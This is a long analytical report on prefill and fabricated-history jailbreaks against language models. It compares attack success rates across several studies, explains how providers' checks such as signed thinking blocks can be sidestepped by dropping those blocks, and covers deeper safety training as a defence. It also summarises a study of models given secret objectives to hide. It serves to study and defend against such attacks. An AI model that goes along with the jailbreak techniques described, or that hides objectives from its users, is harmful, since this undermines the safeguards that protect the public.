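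People who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to embarrass it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, draw on earlier work arguing that this pressure exists even without censorship. Bucknall and Trager propose an independent board, which would help, but only if the company couldn't overrule it. They admit they haven't settled who belongs in which tier, what counts as research, or how to make these decisions fairly.

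Vetting criteria will probably favour established institutions. Kwon, an independent researcher who ran some of the most informative experiments available on prefilled models, might not be approved. Adan and colleagues looked at 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. In one of those tests, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work. In every case where evaluators designed a test but did not control the computing or model access behind it, they had at most partial independence. Limiting prefill to vetted users could easily repeat this pattern, with a few well-connected groups running the tests and everyone else contributing questions.

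Results from privileged access are also hard to check. Bucknall and Trager concede that confidentiality terms could limit what researchers publish. Wang and colleagues released their code and data and used publicly available models, so others can rerun their tests while those models remain available. But Anthropic is retiring Sonnet 4.5, one of the eight models in the preference test, and its replacements reject prefill. Bucknall and Trager recommend keeping old models available to researchers for this reason. A second vetted team could repeat the first team's tests on newer models, but only with the same company's permission.

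## Whether blocking the final turn is enough when earlier turns can be edited

Providers that refuse prefill, including OpenAI and Anthropic, generally still let every customer write the model's earlier replies. Someone trying to misuse the model can't make its next reply open with agreement, but they can send a history in which it has already agreed.

Sanders's proposal would still let customers edit earlier turns. That makes sense if prefilling the final reply is a much stronger tool for misuse than inventing earlier replies, because banning prefill then removes most of the danger. If invented replies work about as well, the ban takes a useful feature from honest developers, while misusers only have to write a few more lines of code to get around it.

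### Why providers accept turns the model didn't write

A provider could reject every assistant turn that its own model didn't produce, but it would need a way to recognise those turns. A stateless server keeps no copy of past replies to compare them with.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to write the model's turns themselves. A shop that wants suppliers' messages turned into records can write three examples as past exchanges, each with a supplier's message and the ideal record as the model's reply. These replies show the model the exact format the shop wants, and the model tends to follow it when the fourth message arrives.

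Moving a conversation between models has the same effect. Software may send easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so each model receives replies that the other wrote. Anthropic supports this on its own platform. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to another model, the server removes Fable's reasoning and the request still succeeds.

Developers most need to edit earlier turns when they run agents, because an agent's conversation grows with every step. Suppose an agent reads a 20,000-token file at step 3, then rewrites the file at step 4. The old copy is wrong, but the model reads it again at every later step. Over 40 more steps, that adds up to 800,000 input tokens, or $3.20 on Opus 5.5 before any discount for cached input. The developer will want to delete the outdated tool result, perhaps along with the assistant turn that contains the tool call. When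 the conversation gets too long, the developer also needs compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

A history with a file deleted, a worked example and a misuser's fabricated history all reach the server as lists of messages ending with an ordinary user message. A rule about the order of messages can identify a prefill, but it can't tell these three apart.

### How far invented turns weaken refusals

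In the earlier example, a prefill raised Model A's harmful answers from 1.9% to 95% by skipping its opening refusal. An invented history leaves the first token to the model, so it can only make that refusal less likely. If it cut opening refusals from 98% to 60%, Model A would give harmful answers to 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, of harmful requests. To match the prefill, the history would have to remove opening refusals entirely or also make the model less likely to refuse partway through its reply.

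Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) compare the two methods directly in *Spilling the Beans*, a study of how to get models to admit to hidden goals. They gave models long tasks with a secret objective in the system prompt, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights or sharing a user's location with an outsider. The system prompt also told the model to keep the objective confidential. After the task, the researchers asked the model one multiple-choice question and three open ones.

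The researchers split each objective into three details and repeated the questioning ten times per transcript. They counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in at least half of the repetitions. In one condition they invented the model's first answer, an admission that it had a secret objective, and let the model answer the later questions itself. In the other they prefilled the start of the model's reply.

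| Model | No invented text | Invented earlier turn | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 40% of details | Up to 71% | 100% on all four tasks |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | Not possible through OpenAI's API |

The "up to" figures are the highest among the tasks, so Sonnet 4's averages were probably lower. The prefilled reply still clearly worked better than the invented turn, but it also produced less reliable answers. When the system prompt included a harmless cover story, the share of true details fell by 40 to 48% on three of the four tasks, and Claude mentioned the cover story in at least 97% of trials.

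This experiment measures whether a model breaks an instruction to keep a secret, not whether it answers a request it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Li and colleagues also note that Claude was more inclined to confess even without prefilling, so the effect of prefilling may not carry over to other models.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a preference test unrelated to harm. By the rates they report, Opus 4.5 returned to its own choice about 33% of the time after an invented earlier turn and about 19% of the time after a prefilled reply.

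The informal test that Abhinav Pola posted in support of Sanders did use a dangerous subject, and it suggests that a long invented history can greatly reduce refusals. The questions came from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. After 100 invented exchanges in the API's own user and assistant roles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined only 1.5% of the questions. When the exchanges arrived as plain text with typed speaker labels, it declined every question. If a history cut Model A's opening refusals to 1.5%, the model would give harmful answers 94% of the time, almost as often as under a prefill.

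That result is striking, but it comes from one comment about one old model. The comment doesn't include a refusal rate for the same questions without invented turns, so it is unclear how much those turns reduced refusals. The test was also multiple choice, and a model that picks a letter might still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

Do's tests through Azure may also be evidence on this question. GPT-4o was probably writing new replies there, and if so, the supposed prefills were just the last turns of an invented history. Only 6 of 420 requests (1.4%) succeeded. The difference from Pola's result could come from the model, the number of invented turns or the kind of request.

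These results suggest that a prefill is stronger than one invented turn, and that many invented turns may close much of the gap on some models. If so, banning prefill makes misuse less convenient but doesn't stop it. However, none of the tests used both methods on the same harmful requests, and outsiders can't run that comparison on the newest Claude models because those reject prefill.

### What preserved thinking checks

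Anthropic does now check part of the history. The feature, called preserved thinking, took effect for accounts created from 31 August 2026, and it concerns Claude's encrypted thinking blocks. Each block carries a signature, a string of characters that the server can check against the rest of the request. As Anthropic describes it, the process works like this:

1. Claude reasons and replies. The signature on the thinking block covers the system prompt, the set of tools and every message before the block.
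2. The customer adds a new message and sends the conversation back, thinking blocks included.
3. For each block, the server checks whether the current model can read it and whether everything before it is unchanged.
4. If the model can't read the block, the server drops it and carries on. If earlier text has changed, the server rejects the request with an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped.

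The signature handles earlier thinking blocks separately from the text, with each block recording the one before it. A developer can remove blocks from the start of this chain, but removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones.

| Change between two requests | Effect on later thinking blocks |
|---|---|
| Add messages at the end | Still valid |
| Change a setting such as the maximum length of the reply | Still valid |
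| Let Anthropic's server summarise or clear older content | Still valid, because the check uses what the customer sent |
| Edit, reorder or delete an earlier message | Invalid |
| Rewrite the system prompt, or rename or edit a tool | Invalid |
| Link to an image that has since changed | Invalid |

By default, the API returns an error that names the first block that failed. A customer who would rather continue can set the API to drop blocks instead. The server then removes the failed block and every thinking block after it, lists them in its response and doesn't charge for them. Claude answers without seeing that reasoning and may have to work it out again, so Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that this can greatly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. Software that relies on the setting has to send it with every request.

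Whether the rule applies to a customer depends on the model and the age of the customer's account. The last column of this table shows a second restriction, which stops an account from reading another's thinking blocks unless the two are linked.

| Model | Accounts that can't edit around thinking blocks | Blocks tied to the account that made them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
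| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic's early documentation said that models after Fable 5.1 would enforce the check for everyone. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 did not, and the change came with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because they show the highest concentration of abuse related to distillation (training another model on Claude's output). The rule also covers accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which settles part of the disagreement about Bedrock, at least for these models.

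The age rule can make failures confusing. A company's agent software may run without errors on its own older account but fail for a customer who signed up in October, even with the same code and model. Any account can turn the check on, so the company can test for these errors before its customers run into them.

### An agent session that fails

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on Fable 5.2 and has followed Anthropic's advice to put reminders in the user's turn instead of a prefill. After each tool result, the software adds a line telling the model to ask for several files at once. On the next request it deletes the old line, so that reminders don't pile up. These are the messages in the session's second and third requests:

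| Message | Second request | Third request |
|---|---|---|
| 0, user | "Fix the failing test" | Unchanged |
| 1, assistant | Thinking A, then a call to read the test file | Unchanged |
| 2, user | Contents of the test file, plus the reminder | Contents of the test file only |
| 3, assistant | Not yet written | Thinking B, then a call to read the source file |
| 4, user | Not yet sent | Contents of the source file, plus the reminder |

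The second request succeeds because nothing before thinking A has changed. Claude then produces thinking B after reading message 2 with the reminder in it. The third request omits the reminder from message 2, so the text before thinking B no longer matches thinking B's signature. The API returns an error that points to message 3, and resending the request produces the same error.

The error is confusing because it mentions the thinking block, which the developer hasn't touched, when the cause is one deleted line in the message before it.

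If the developer chooses to have blocks dropped instead, the agent keeps running but loses most of its reasoning. Every thinking block from B onwards is dropped from each request, leaving only thinking A. By the fiftieth request, the model would see its reasoning from only the first of its 49 earlier steps.

Anthropic offers a way to make the reminder expire without deleting it. The software sends it as a separate system message, marked to expire at the next user message (tool results count as user messages). The server then stops showing the reminder to Claude and charging for it, but the message stays in the customer's list, so the text before thinking B doesn't change. A simpler fix is to leave the old reminders in place and let the model act on the newest.

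### What agent developers have to change

Deleted reminders are the most common edit, according to Anthropic's documentation, though its support article says compaction is probably the most common reason for having to change an integration. The general rule is to treat the conversation as a list that only grows. For most software that means changes in several places:

- **Past replies:** The software must store each reply exactly as it arrived and send it back in the same order, including thinking blocks that look empty.
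- **System prompt:** Many agents rewrite it on every request to update the time or the remaining budget. They should fix it at the start and announce later changes in a system message at the point where they happen.
- **Tools:** The developer declares the full set at the start, then offers or withdraws individual tools with messages. A tool that the software discovers later can join the list if its loading is deferred.
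- **Images and documents:** A link to "the latest screenshot" breaks the check when the picture changes, so the developer should upload each file once and refer to the stored copy.

The simplest form of compaction puts a summary of the whole session and the next instruction into one user message. No old thinking blocks remain to cause a failure, and Anthropic says this works about as well as more elaborate schemes for most workloads. Some developers prefer to summarise the older turns and keep the recent ones word for word. They have to strip the thinking blocks from the turns they keep, or have the server drop them, because Claude produced that reasoning when the older turns were still in the conversation.

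If the model has called a tool and is waiting for the result, the developer shouldn't compact the conversation until the model has finished that step with its reasoning intact. A developer who wants to cut a single exchange from the middle of a conversation can't keep the later reasoning unless Anthropic's server does the cutting.

To find these problems, a developer can record a few consecutive requests and compare them. Everything except the newly added messages should be byte-for-byte identical. Keeping the start of a conversation unchanged also saves money, because the server can reuse more of its cached work.

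### What the check is for, and what it leaves alone

Anthropic says it made the change to prevent distillation. It encrypts thinking blocks so that rivals can't collect Claude's reasoning, but a customer who edited the conversation before a block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Tying blocks to an account makes it harder to move harvested transcripts to a new account after a ban. It also protects private information in a transcript that someone shares or leaks.

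Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. It argues that rivals have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, and gives the Chinese company Zhipu as an example.

Anthropic estimates that its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the same estimate for extracted reasoning tokens. The company's own figures cover several measures at once, including blocking networks of proxy accounts, so they don't show how much the check on edited history contributed.

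The documentation gives another reason, closer to the worry about jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't want reasoning to be "replayed under another, potentially adversarial set of instructions". For example, Claude might conclude from the system prompt that a request is legitimate. Without the check, a customer could keep that reasoning and change the system prompt that justified it.

But the check protects only reasoning. A customer who removes every thinking block can edit the remaining text freely, and Anthropic suggests removing them when software runs into the error and can't have the server drop the blocks. A fabricated history like Pola's has no thinking blocks, so the server has nothing to compare. Editing this way loses Claude's earlier reasoning, which hampers an agent in the middle of a repair but doesn't matter to someone who invented the whole conversation.

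Preserved thinking therefore doesn't close the gap that a ban on prefill leaves, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. It may even burden honest developers more than dishonest ones, because honest developers edit conversations that contain real work.

### When the provider keeps the history

If customers can edit earlier turns because they hold the only copy of the conversation, the provider could keep its own copy. Anthropic began testing this in November 2026 with message threads. Its stated purpose, in *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026), is speed. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests in a session, and sending hundreds of thousands of tokens each time delays the reply. With threads, the customer sends the full conversation in the first request, and after that only the new messages and the previous response's identifier. For requests of 500,000 to a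 million tokens in Claude Code, the median wait for the first token fell by about 35%. Claude still reads the whole conversation every time, so the customer pays for the same number of tokens.

The customer can't rewrite the stored history while a thread lasts. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claude API* that the system prompt, tools, choice of model and reasoning settings stay as they were in the first request. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic prueba hilos de mensajes para acelerar agentes de larga duración*, customers also can't list, read or delete threads.

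But this prevents edits only within that thread. The customer writes the first request and can fill it with invented replies. A thread also expires five minutes after its last request, and the customer must then start a new one by sending the full conversation from their own copy. Anyone who wants to change an earlier turn can edit that copy and start a new thread with it at any time.

Threads would have prevented the failure in the coding example, since the software would never have resent message 2. After a pause, though, the check would fail again if the developer's own copy lacked the old reminder, because the request that started the new thread would contain thinking B after altered text.

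OpenAI stores responses for much longer, 30 days by default unless the developer turns storage off, according to Diario TI. Its API lets a customer continue from an earlier response by giving its identifier. But customers can also add invented assistant messages to a stored conversation, or ignore the stored copy and send their own history.

| Arrangement | Who holds the history | Where an invented assistant turn can enter |
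|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | The customer | Anywhere before the final message |
| Ordinary requests with preserved thinking | The customer | Anywhere, though the customer loses any later reasoning |
| Anthropic's message threads | Anthropic for up to an hour after the last use, plus the customer's copy | The request that starts a thread |
| OpenAI's stored conversations | OpenAI | A message the customer adds to the record |

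Neither company's storage prevents developers from editing the history, and storage alone doesn't remove the need to edit, because an agent that fills its context window still has to shorten the conversation. Anthropic's other features do more to remove that need. If the server can summarise old turns, clear stale tool results and withdraw tools, an honest developer has fewer reasons to edit the history. Fewer honest customers would therefore object if a provider later decided to forbid editing.

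To prevent invented turns, a provider would have to accept only histories that it had stored itself, as a chat app does. Developers could no longer bring in a conversation from another company's model or write examples as past replies, though they could move the examples into a user message. Customers who don't let providers keep their data would lose more, because they couldn't hold a conversation longer than one exchange. Anthropic's threads, which store histories, aren't available under its zero-retention agreements, and an organisation set up to handle American health data gets an error if it tries to use one.

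Signing the text of each reply would avoid the storage problem. The customer would still keep the history, and the server could recognise which turns its model had written. Instead of rejecting the others, it could show them to the model as quoted text, which would accurately describe a worked example or another model's reply. Pola found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined every question when the exchanges came as plain text, which suggests that quoting might reduce the effect of a fabricated history. That is only one result on one model, and developers would need to know whether examples still work as well when the model no longer reads them as its own.

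## How much prefill adds to what a misuser can already do

Blocking prefill, or showing invented turns to the model as quotations, protects people only if misusers can't get the same help some other way. What matters is the marginal risk, meaning the extra harm that becomes possible when a provider offers prefill:

marginal risk of prefill = harm possible with prefill − harm possible without it

Misusers usually have some chance of success without prefill. They can repeat a request until the model complies, try another jailbreak, or download an open-weight model. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a crime, 80 would get it by other means, and 90 get it once prefill is available. Prefill then helps 10 more people, although a test of prefill alone might show a 90% success rate.

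Sanders accepted that the difference might be small. Measuring it requires comparing the same model with and without prefill, which not every test does.

### Fifty open-weight models, with and without prefill

The largest comparison comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models from six developers on 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried each request with 115 different prefills, made up of five versions of each of 23 kinds. As a baseline, they sent the same request 115 times with no prefill.

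Two judge models read the replies without seeing the prefills. One scored how much a reply would help the misuser, from 0 to 5, and the other gave a yes or no. A reply counted as a success only if it got at least a 4 from the first judge and a yes from the second. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 replies succeeded.

| Model | 115 tries without prefill | 115 tries with prefill | Points added |
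|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta) | 93.3% | 98.3% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 83.2% | 99.4% | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (Meta) | 78.2% | 97.2% | 19 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 16.2% | 96.1% | 80 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 8.9% | 100% | 91 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct, July 2025 version (Alibaba) | 0.6% | 96.6% | 96 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking (Alibaba) | 0.6% | 75.4% | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), prefill in the reasoning | 0.6% | 25.1% | 25 |

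Prefill adds little to the first three models because a misuser who keeps retrying can already get harmful answers from them, though it does save effort. With only five tries per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 67% of requests without prefill and 93% with the best kind of prefill. For models that refuse reliably, such as Qwen3 235B, prefill accounts for almost all of the success rate. A provider therefore adds more risk by offering prefill on a model that otherwise refuses reliably than on one that is already easy to misuse.

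Larger models did no better. Size made a clear difference in only one family, the July 2025 reasoning versions of Qwen3, where the rate with prefill rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion.

The result for gpt-oss-120b depends on where the prefill goes. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled its reasoning, the model mostly identified the request as disallowed under OpenAI's rules and refused. When they prefilled the answer with no reasoning before it, the model gave a harmful answer to every request at least once.

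Skipping the reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b worse at hard problems. Almost all of the prefills lowered its score on a maths benchmark by 10 to 54 points, from 96.2% without prefill. A misuser who needs difficult chemistry worked out might get a compliant but unreliable assistant. But a prefill that the researchers tailored to the model with little effort succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered its maths score by only 4.8 points. Qwen3-Next's score fell little or not at all with most prefills.

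These rates probably overstate what a misuser would gain from a hosted reasoning model. In most of the reasoning models, the harmful text appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted those cases as successes, which is fair for a model running on someone's own computer, where the user can read the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic encrypt their models' reasoning, so their customers might see only the refusal.

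The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, because that would have required sensitive expertise. They expect most of the answers to be correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. But their requests were mostly general, and a misuser with a specific technical problem might get worse help.

Someone who downloads a model can also alter it so that it no longer refuses, and other people have already published altered versions. Struppek and colleagues tested three of these without prefill, with five tries per request. The altered gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and Qwen3-Next Thinking to 78.2%, about the same as the ordinary versions with all 115 prefills. GPT-5.2 compared the best answers from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers better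 in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but rated the altered models' answers better in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models. So for an open-weight model running privately, prefill mostly adds convenience, plus better answers on some models.

### Hosted models

Nobody can publish an altered copy of a hosted model, because its parameters stay with the provider. The comparison there is with other jailbreaks.

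Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, using six hosted models that accepted prefill at the time. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied hidden goals.) They used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and had a model judge the replies. They tested one fixed prefill, an existing jailbreak that changes only the user's message, and both together. The last column shows how much the fixed prefill adds for a misuser who already has the other jailbreak.

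| Model | Fixed prefill alone | Prompt-only jailbreak | Both | Points added by prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 89.6% | 95.7% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 76.4% | 90.8% | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 72.9% | 87.2% | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 63.7% | 74.4% | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 37.7% | 72.7% | 35.0 |

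The prompt-only jailbreak succeeded more often than the fixed prefill on five of the six models, by 60 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A misuser would still have had that jailbreak if the provider had banned prefill. But prefill raised the success rate on every model, and nearly doubled it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the prompt-only jailbreak worked least often.

Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the prefill after each failure until a judge accepted the reply or the tries ran out. This method succeeded on 99.6% of requests for DeepSeek V3 and 87.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's replies often broke off after a few words, and the researchers suspect a separate filter stopped them. If so, part of Claude's resistance came from a filter like Anthropic's classifiers rather than from its training.

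The same study used two controls to check that the compliant opening caused the harmful answers. Prefilling irrelevant text produced harmful answers to between 1.2% and 7.9% of requests, depending on the model. Asking in the user's message for a reply that began with a particular phrase did so for at most 1.2%. ProAndMax's package does something similar to the second control, which suggests that it has almost none of a prefill's ability to overcome refusals.

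Trend Micro's test is smaller and less informative about how much risk prefill adds. Do ran no control without prefill, so some of the successful attempts might have succeeded anyway. Among the seven models that accepted the request, the success rate ran from 0.5% of attempts for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 8.3%. The scanner Do used is part of a security product that Trend Micro sells. Do describes 14 variants and 30 prompts for each of two objectives, which would make 840 attempts per model, but reports 420.

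Some of the successes were also minor. In one, Gemini wrote a single line of code that makes a web page show a pop-up, a common example in beginners' guides to web security. In another, a model output its system prompt along with made-up configuration settings.

Do records a 0% attack success rate for three models because their hosts rejected the prefill, so no request reached the models. Claude Opus 4.6 might still have answered some of the same requests under a different jailbreak, so a provider that quoted the 0% as its overall protection would overstate it.

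### Why the figures run from under 5% to nearly 100%

The three tests count different things.

| Test | Requests | What counts as a success | Judge | Range with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | 179, mostly about weapons | Any of 115 replies to a request | Two models, which must agree | 25% to 100% |
| Li and colleagues, fixed prefill | 520 harmful requests of many kinds | The reply to one prefill | One model | 4% to 91% |
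| Li and colleagues, iterated prefill | The same 520 | Any reply in a series, each prefill improved after the last failure | One model | 12% to 99.6% |
| Do | Malicious code and system prompts | Each attempt counted separately | Trend Micro's scanner | 0.5% to 15.7% |

One model shows how much the rule matters. Do reports that Qwen3-32B gave in on 3.3% of attempts. Struppek and colleagues report 97.8% for the same model. Both can be true, because a small chance per attempt becomes a large chance over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

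1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and multiplying it by itself n times gives the chance that they all fail. With Do's counts, the formula gives:

| Model in Do's test | Successes in 420 attempts | Per attempt | Chance in 5 tries | Chance in 20 tries | Chance in 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 3.3% | 16% | 49% | 98% |
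| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 8.3% | 35% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 15.7% | 57% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The 98% for Qwen3-32B almost exactly matches Struppek and colleagues' measurement, but the match is partly luck, since the two tests used different requests, prefills and judges.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning a failed attempt on a request doesn't make the next one any less likely to succeed. That is a strong assumption, because models refuse some requests consistently and answer others easily. Suppose a third of requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the rest never do. The average is still 3.3% per attempt, but 115 tries on each request would break only a third of them. When success rates vary between requests, the formula always overestimates how many will succeed.

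Without prefill, GLM-4.7 gave a harmful answer to 28 of the 179 requests in the most successful group of five tries. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, 115 tries would have produced harmful answers to about 98% of the requests, but they did so for only 29. Picking the best group overstates the usual success rate, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. GLM-4.7 seems to have a fixed set of weapons requests that it will answer, and more tries add little to it.

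Measured success rates depend almost as much on which judge scores the replies as on how successes are counted. With the most effective kind of prefill, attacks on Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded 88% of the time according to one judge and 97% according to the other. When both judges had to approve the same reply, the highest rate for any kind of prefill fell to 32%.

How much prefill adds can also depend on which requests are tested. Prefill raised the share of weapons requests that DeepSeek-R1 answered harmfully from 83% to 99%, an increase of 16 percentage points. On a second set, which Struppek and colleagues drew from topics such as disinformation, hate and non-violent crime, the model's rate rose from 22% to 90% under the same counting rule, an increase of 68 points.

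The right rule depends on the misuser. Someone running an open-weight model at home can try 115 times for the price of electricity, and nobody will notice. On a hosted API, each time one account repeats the same weapons question, the provider has another chance to spot the pattern and close the account. A low success rate per attempt therefore gives more protection there, provided that someone is monitoring. A novice also has to recognise which answer is correct, so one good reply among 114 bad ones may not be much use.

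### The argument from open-weight models

Misusers can prefill a downloaded model, so banning prefill on hosted services may inconvenience honest customers without stopping any misusers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that safeguards hardly got in the way when the institute tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused but complied after a few repeated attempts, so a misuser with these tasks in mind wouldn't need prefill.

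The price of open-weight models wouldn't stop a misuser either. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models can also produce attacks on real software. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each release cost roughly $1,000 to attack.

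A ban still withholds the extra help that more capable hosted models could give. Estimates of their lead from 2026 agree fairly well:

| Source | Date | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | An index that combines many benchmarks | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
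| Raschka | December | Days taken to reach an earlier frontier score | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Raschka, an AI researcher who writes books on language models. His two figures show how much the answer depends on which open model one picks.

It isn't clear that open models are catching up. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber through most of 2025 and a shorter one in July, but Epoch AI's October estimate is near the top of AISI's range. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in early 2026. These are different tests of different models, and a change of a month or two could be noise.

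Banning prefill on each new hosted model would do little to prevent misuse once open-weight models catch up, a few months later. Suppose a hosted model released in January is the first that can help an amateur break into a hospital's network. If the gap is four to seven months, an open-weight model with the same ability would arrive between May and August, and refusing prefill on the January model would then protect hospitals very little. AISI describes the months in between as time for defenders to prepare.

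The value of that lead may change abruptly. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. A model four months behind has nearly the same abilities when the frontier has barely moved, but after a sudden jump it can lack the dangerous ability altogether.

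The gap also varies by subject. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the open models have matched. The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, so open models may have caught up in that subject.

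Banning prefill on hosted models would do little to stop scam emails, because scammers can use open-weight models that write well enough to be convincing. For weapons, a provider's classifiers may already catch most of what a prefill would let through. A ban would probably help most against advanced hacking, where the newest hosted models are several months ahead of open-weight ones and a working attack on unpatched software can do its damage within days.

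## Whether deeper safety training makes prefill access safe

Banning prefill leaves the underlying weakness in the model. A provider could instead try to train the model to go back to refusing even after its reply has begun to comply. If that worked well enough, customers could keep prefill on the newest models too.

In the earlier example, Model A switched to refusing after a compliant opening only 5% of the time. Deeper safety training tries to raise that figure. Researchers have also tried changing how the server runs the model, without changing the model itself.

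### Training on replies that have already gone wrong

Qi and colleagues followed their diagnosis of shallow alignment with a remedy. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat and prepared 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They then trained the model to minimise

α × average of [−log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) × average of [−log p(y′ | x′)]

The quantity −log p is large when the model gives the desired text a low probability. In the first part, the model receives the instruction and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and the desired text is the refusal. In the second, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training. The second part keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2, so the second part had four times the weight of the first.

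The software picks k, the length of the harmful opening in tokens, at random. Half the time k is zero and the example is an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, so about 30% of all examples contain more than 40 harmful tokens.

Suppose the instruction asks how to do something dangerous, the harmful answer is 300 tokens long, and the software draws k = 12. The model receives the instruction and the first 12 tokens of the answer, which stop mid-sentence. Training pushes it to write the refusal next, without finishing the sentence. It doesn't push the model to write the 12 harmful tokens, because they are only part of the input.

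If the refusal has 20 tokens, and the model at first gives a probability of 0.1% to the first token and 90% to each of the others, the first contributes −ln 0.001, or 6.9, to the error. The other 19 contribute about 2.0 in total. More than three quarters of the error therefore comes from the step where the model has to switch to refusing, which ordinary safety training almost never includes.

The table shows the share of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions that yielded an answer GPT-4 judged harmful.

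| Prefilled harmful tokens | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against attacks that don't use prefill. An attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request succeeded on 18.4% of the instructions, down from 36.5%. The model's ordinary answers got only slightly worse. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining.

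These are good results for such a small amount of data, but they come from one old model with 7 billion parameters. The test used prefills of up to 40 tokens and the training used up to 100, so the test didn't include any prefills longer than those in training. The rates are also for single replies, and a misuser who kept trying would succeed more often.

### What happens when the prefill gets longer

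Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prefills in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests, then cut off its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens, at different points to make prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. They counted a refusal if the tested model's next 50 tokens contained a phrase from a list.

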